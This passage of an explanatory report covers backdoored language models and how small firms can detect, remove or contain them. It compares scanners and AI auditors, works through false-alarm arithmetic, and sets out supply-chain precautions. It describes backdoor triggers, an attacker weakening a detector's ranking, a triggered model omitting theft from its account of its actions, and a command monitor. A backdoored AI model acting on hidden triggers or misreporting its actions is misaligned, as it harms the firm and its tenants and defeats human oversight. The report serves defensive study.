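However, ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights. In another of Tanveer's tests, a harmless fine-tuned model scored 14.1 on the same measure, and one with a trained backdoor scored 14.6. A buyer can therefore learn little about a change's purpose from its size. The comparison is even harder for a compressed copy like the property manager's, because rounding changes almost every weight.

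Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried to identify what a change made by fine-tuning does. A script lists the words the change affects most on one page. A commercial language model then reads the page, along with a short description of the fine-tuning's intended purpose. Bulut's main backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address. On a typical page, one row showed that the fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test", the end of the correct address.

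The method found most of these backdoors but none of those in adapters. Another method that needs less compute did better. It runs the original model and the fine-tuned copy on six ordinary tasks and lists the words the copy is more likely to write than the original. Even without the trigger, the backdoor seems to make the attacker's word slightly more likely, so the comparison can reveal the backdoor even when the model's answers look normal.

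Bulut designed the page for this kind of backdoor, and it worked poorly on others. It revealed none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address. This is a serious gap, because a thief would probably choose an address that looked almost right to avoid notice. When another language model proposed new kinds of backdoor, the method found only 2 of 16. Bulut also couldn't show that the language model read the page better than a simple script.

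Bulut reports that a study by Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft let two leading AI models inspect the weights of larger models and run them. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the models with edited neurons, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Both flagged very few unedited models, but GPT-6 Astra reached no verdict on nearly all of those. This kind of audit could eventually suit a small firm, because a contractor could ask a coding agent to do it, but for now it misses too many backdoors for a clean verdict to offer much assurance.

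Haselhorst and colleagues' method requires a trusted model, which doesn't have to be the exact model the suspect was made from. They train the trusted model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect's. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wide range of prompts and rank the topics by how much the models' internal activity differs.

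One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups of prompts, even though they didn't set off the backdoor. A tester can therefore find a topic-based trigger by using prompts on related topics. This is much less useful when the trigger is a random string, which has no related topics. The method also produces only a ranking, which a person must interpret, and it requires a separate training run for each suspect model.

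Haselhorst and colleagues found that an attacker who tried to hide from this method damaged the backdoor. But in one attempt, the Harry Potter prompts fell to 31st place while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. A thief might accept that rate, although the backdoor also activated on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it.

| Method | What it needs besides the suspect model | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Number of weights |
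|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | A test for the kind of harm | 36 of 41 (fixed phrase), 5 of 6 (insecure code) | 0 of 13 | 270 million to 14 billion |
| Neural Sentinel | Nothing | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17, but all marked suspicious | About 2 to 8 billion in the first eight tested |
| Language model reading a summary of the weight change | The original, clean fine-tuned copies and a description of the intended change | 40 of 47, but 0 of 48 adapters | 7 of 320 | 270 million |
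| Language model reading a comparison of outputs | The original, sample tasks and the same description | 46 of 47, and 41 of 48 adapters | 1 of 240, and 1 of 48 adapters | 270 million |
| Audit by GPT-6 Astra | Access to the AI auditor | 73% of 114 | 1 of 103, with no verdict on the other 102 | 8 to 31 billion |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | Access to the AI auditor | 56% of 114 | 2 of 103 | 8 to 31 billion |
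| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A trusted model and a training run | All 8 stood out | Gives a ranking, not a verdict | 7 to 9 billion |

These rates aren't directly comparable because each study used different backdoors. Bulut repeated the weight-summary test on a smaller scale, using a model with 1 billion weights. The method found all nine backdoors and flagged none of the 27 clean models.

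Other detectors are specifically for adapters. In CrowdStrike's two-stage check, as Bulut describes it, the first stage works out which words an adapter's changes affect. If those words look suspicious, the second stage searches for a trigger by measuring how likely the model is to write particular words. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses only the adapter's weights. Its detector separated backdoored from clean adapters for three base models with roughly 2 to 3 billion weights, so an adapter's weights can contain detectable signs of a backdoor, despite Bulut's failure with adapters. But the detector needed 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones for each base model, a collection that a hub could assemble but a dental practice couldn't.

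### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 1 model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 2% of clean ones. The rate of 1 in 10,000 is invented, but the scanner is about as good as the better ones in the table. If it checked a million models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 backdoored models | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 clean models | 19,998 | 979,902 |

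Only 90 of the 20,088 alarms would be real, or about 1 in 220. The same result comes from Bayes' rule:

$$
P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.02 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0045
$$

Half the alarms would be real only if the scanner wrongly flagged no more than about 1 in 11,000 clean models. To show that it was this accurate, researchers would have to run it on more than 30,000 clean models without a false alarm. Bulut's main test, which was unusually large, used 960.

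This is a serious problem for a hub that scans every upload, but less so for a buyer. The contractor who scans one model has a 2% chance of a false alarm and can choose another model if that happens. If the scanner passes the model, the chance that it has a backdoor falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 98,000. That reduction may not be worth a day's work, because the risk was already small.

Scanning makes more sense when the buyer already has a reason to suspect the model. If the model came from a new account with a copied description, and the contractor put the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 100, an alarm would have about a 31% chance of being correct. The contractor could also avoid that account.

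A second scanner helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it is equally accurate, about 1 in 6 alarms would be real when both scanners flag a model, compared with 1 in 220 when only one scanner is used. A scanner that reconstructs the trigger, as Microsoft's does, helps even more because someone can enter the trigger and see what happens. Checking an alarm might then take minutes rather than days.

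### Trying to remove a backdoor

Retraining a model without first checking it for a backdoor may not make it safe, because backdoors often survive further training, as described earlier. The method that worked best for Huang and colleagues is beyond an ordinary firm. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that removal by retraining is expensive and often has to be adapted to each model.

Two other approaches avoid retraining but have done little better. Tanveer switched off the least active 1% of neurons in several edited models. This disrupted the hidden output in a Llama model, but Phi-2 still produced its exact marker. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. Steering means pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. A direction based on general questions worked no better than a random one,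 and although one based on the trigger worked better, a buyer wouldn't know the trigger.

Steering can also damage a model's written answers without lowering its scores on multiple-choice tests, so a firm that steers its model might not notice the damage. An ordinary firm that suspects a backdoor should replace the model, because downloading another one costs almost nothing.

### Precautions a small firm can afford

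A small firm can get most of the protection available to it without finding the backdoor. The contractor can reduce the chance of getting a tampered model and limit what the firm would lose if one got through.

| Precaution | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Official publisher | Imitations, and copies altered by strangers in any way | A dishonest developer, poisoned training data or a hijacked account |
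| Fixed version and checksum | Later changes to the repository, and files swapped on a mirror site | Tampering in the version the firm first chose |
| Signed model | Files swapped by anyone without the publisher's signing key | Anything harmful that the publisher signed |
| Safetensors format | Code hidden in the weights file | Other files in the repository, and backdoored weights |
| Remote code off | The publisher's own Python files | Flaws in the standard software, altered templates and backdoored weights |
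| Template comparison | Hidden instructions in the chat template | Backdoored weights and malicious code |
| Isolation | Malicious code reaching the office's files and passwords | Anything the firm gives the model to work with |
| Limited network access | Most ways of sending out stolen data | The connections the model needs for its work |
| Few permissions | Most harmful actions by a triggered model | False or harmful text |
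| Human approval | Actions that a person recognises as wrong | Actions that look normal, and careless approval |

#### Getting the right file

Downloading the model from its official publisher is the best first precaution, because it works against all three kinds of tampering by strangers. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* points out that any edited copy of an open model can contain a backdoor. Abliterated models, which someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests, are a popular example, but a property manager doesn't need one. If the developer doesn't offer a compressed version, the contractor can usually make one from the official weights with free software instead of trusting a volunteer's copy.

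Fixing the version means recording exactly which version of the repository the firm chose and not accepting later ones automatically. By Düzgün's account of the Mir2k attack, a firm that had fixed the first version would not have received the harmful template that came later. Fixing the version would also help against reused account names, because an attacker's new repository wouldn't normally contain the version that the firm's software requests.

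The model should stay unchanged, but the program that runs it needs regular updates, because attackers can exploit flaws in old versions of libraries such as Transformers.

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one. If the contractor's file has the same checksum as the developer's, the two files are the same. Tanveer notes that this check is only as trustworthy as the source of the expected checksum. An attacker who uploads a tampered model can upload a matching checksum next to it, so the contractor should get the checksum from the developer's own website if possible.

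A digital signature deals with part of this problem. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who hijacked the publisher's hub account couldn't produce a valid signature without also stealing the secret key. But the firm can rely on this check only if the developer provides a signature and the firm knows which public key is genuine. Tanveer writes that signatures and records of a model's origin address "important but different questions" from how the model behaves. A developer that had unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data could still give the backdoored model a valid signature.

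#### Closing the easy routes

Choosing safetensors files and leaving remote code disabled take little effort. If a model needs remote code, the contractor has reason to choose another, unless the code comes from a known developer. Neither precaution protects against a backdoor in the weights, and the backdoored adapter that Red Hat tested was in the safetensors format.

Comparing templates takes more effort but no knowledge of machine learning. The contractor can paste the developer's template and the copy's template into any program that highlights differences. Volunteers sometimes correct mistakes in templates, so a difference doesn't prove an attack, but a new condition that checks the user's message for a phrase is suspicious. The contractor has to check the template in the file that the firm will run, as well as any separate settings supplied by the repository's owner. Some programs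 that run models let users supply their own template, so the contractor could use the official one and ignore the one in the file.

#### Limiting the damage

A firm can isolate a model by running it on a separate computer or in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside a real one. Either should have no saved passwords and no access to the office's shared files. Isolation mainly protects against malicious code. It protects much less against a backdoor in the model if the firm then connects the model to its email and tenant database.

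Network limits have a similar weakness. The contractor can block the model's computer from contacting anything except the database and the mail server. The model then can't send a stolen password directly to an attacker's server, but if it is allowed to send email, it could still put tenants' details in a message. Haryati and Zychlinski's backdoor, described earlier, stole a secret even with nearly all other network traffic blocked.

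Permissions therefore matter more than the firewall. The property manager could let the model read only the record of the tenant whose email it is answering, and save replies only as drafts. A triggered model could still write a false deposit figure or insert a bad link, but it couldn't copy the whole database or email a stranger. The database and mail server have to enforce these limits, because a triggered model may not follow instructions in its prompt.

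Firms that want the model to do more should have a person approve its risky actions. That person needs to see the actual command, payment or recipient, because a backdoored model's description of its actions can leave out a theft. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to review each action at first, then gradually switch to automatic approval as the model keeps getting things right. Requiring approval only for payments, new recipients and commands would produce fewer requests, so people would be more likely to read them.

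Software can do some of this checking. Pallakonda and colleagues built a free monitor that inspects each command before it runs. A small classifier sorts commands by risk in about four milliseconds and sends the riskiest to a language model, which uses the conversation to check whether the user's request justifies the command. In a test with 10,007 commands, the recommended version caught every attempted theft and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. All the thefts used the same command, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch thefts that used other commands.

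An agent that ran 200 legitimate commands a day would set off three or four false alarms at that rate. A web agency might put up with this, but a dental practice would probably soon turn the monitor off.

### Whether this is too much for an ordinary firm

Ten precautions are a lot for a firm with no IT staff. Even for a firm that tried 20 community models, the earlier middle estimate of the expected cost of malicious code in models was about $21 a year, less than the cost of an hour of a contractor's time. If the precautions protected only against tampered models, many small firms could reasonably ignore most of them.

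But most of these precautions are normal software hygiene. A careful office already gets its accounting program from the company that makes it, installs updates and doesn't give every employee access to the bank account. Choosing an official model takes no longer than choosing a stranger's copy, and leaving remote code off takes no time. Whoever connects the model to the firm's email must decide what it can access anyway, so granting fewer permissions adds little work.

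These habits also protect against other problems. Tight permissions limit the damage when an outsider hijacks an untampered model through an email or when the model makes a mistake, and both are probably more common than backdoors. It would therefore be unfair to weigh all the effort these habits take against the small risk from tampering alone.

Template comparison and signature checks are less clearly routine precautions, and scanning the weights certainly isn't one. A firm that uses an official model to write drafts can skip the scan. A web agency that gives a community model access to its clients' code has much more reason to run these checks, but using the official version would usually be cheaper.

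Many firms also neglect normal hygiene, which weakens this reply. Criminals still get in through known but unfixed software flaws. A small firm should therefore start with precautions that keep working without anyone's attention. A model that has no permission to send email will still be unable to send it a year later, even if the contractor has left and nobody remembers the reason for the restriction.
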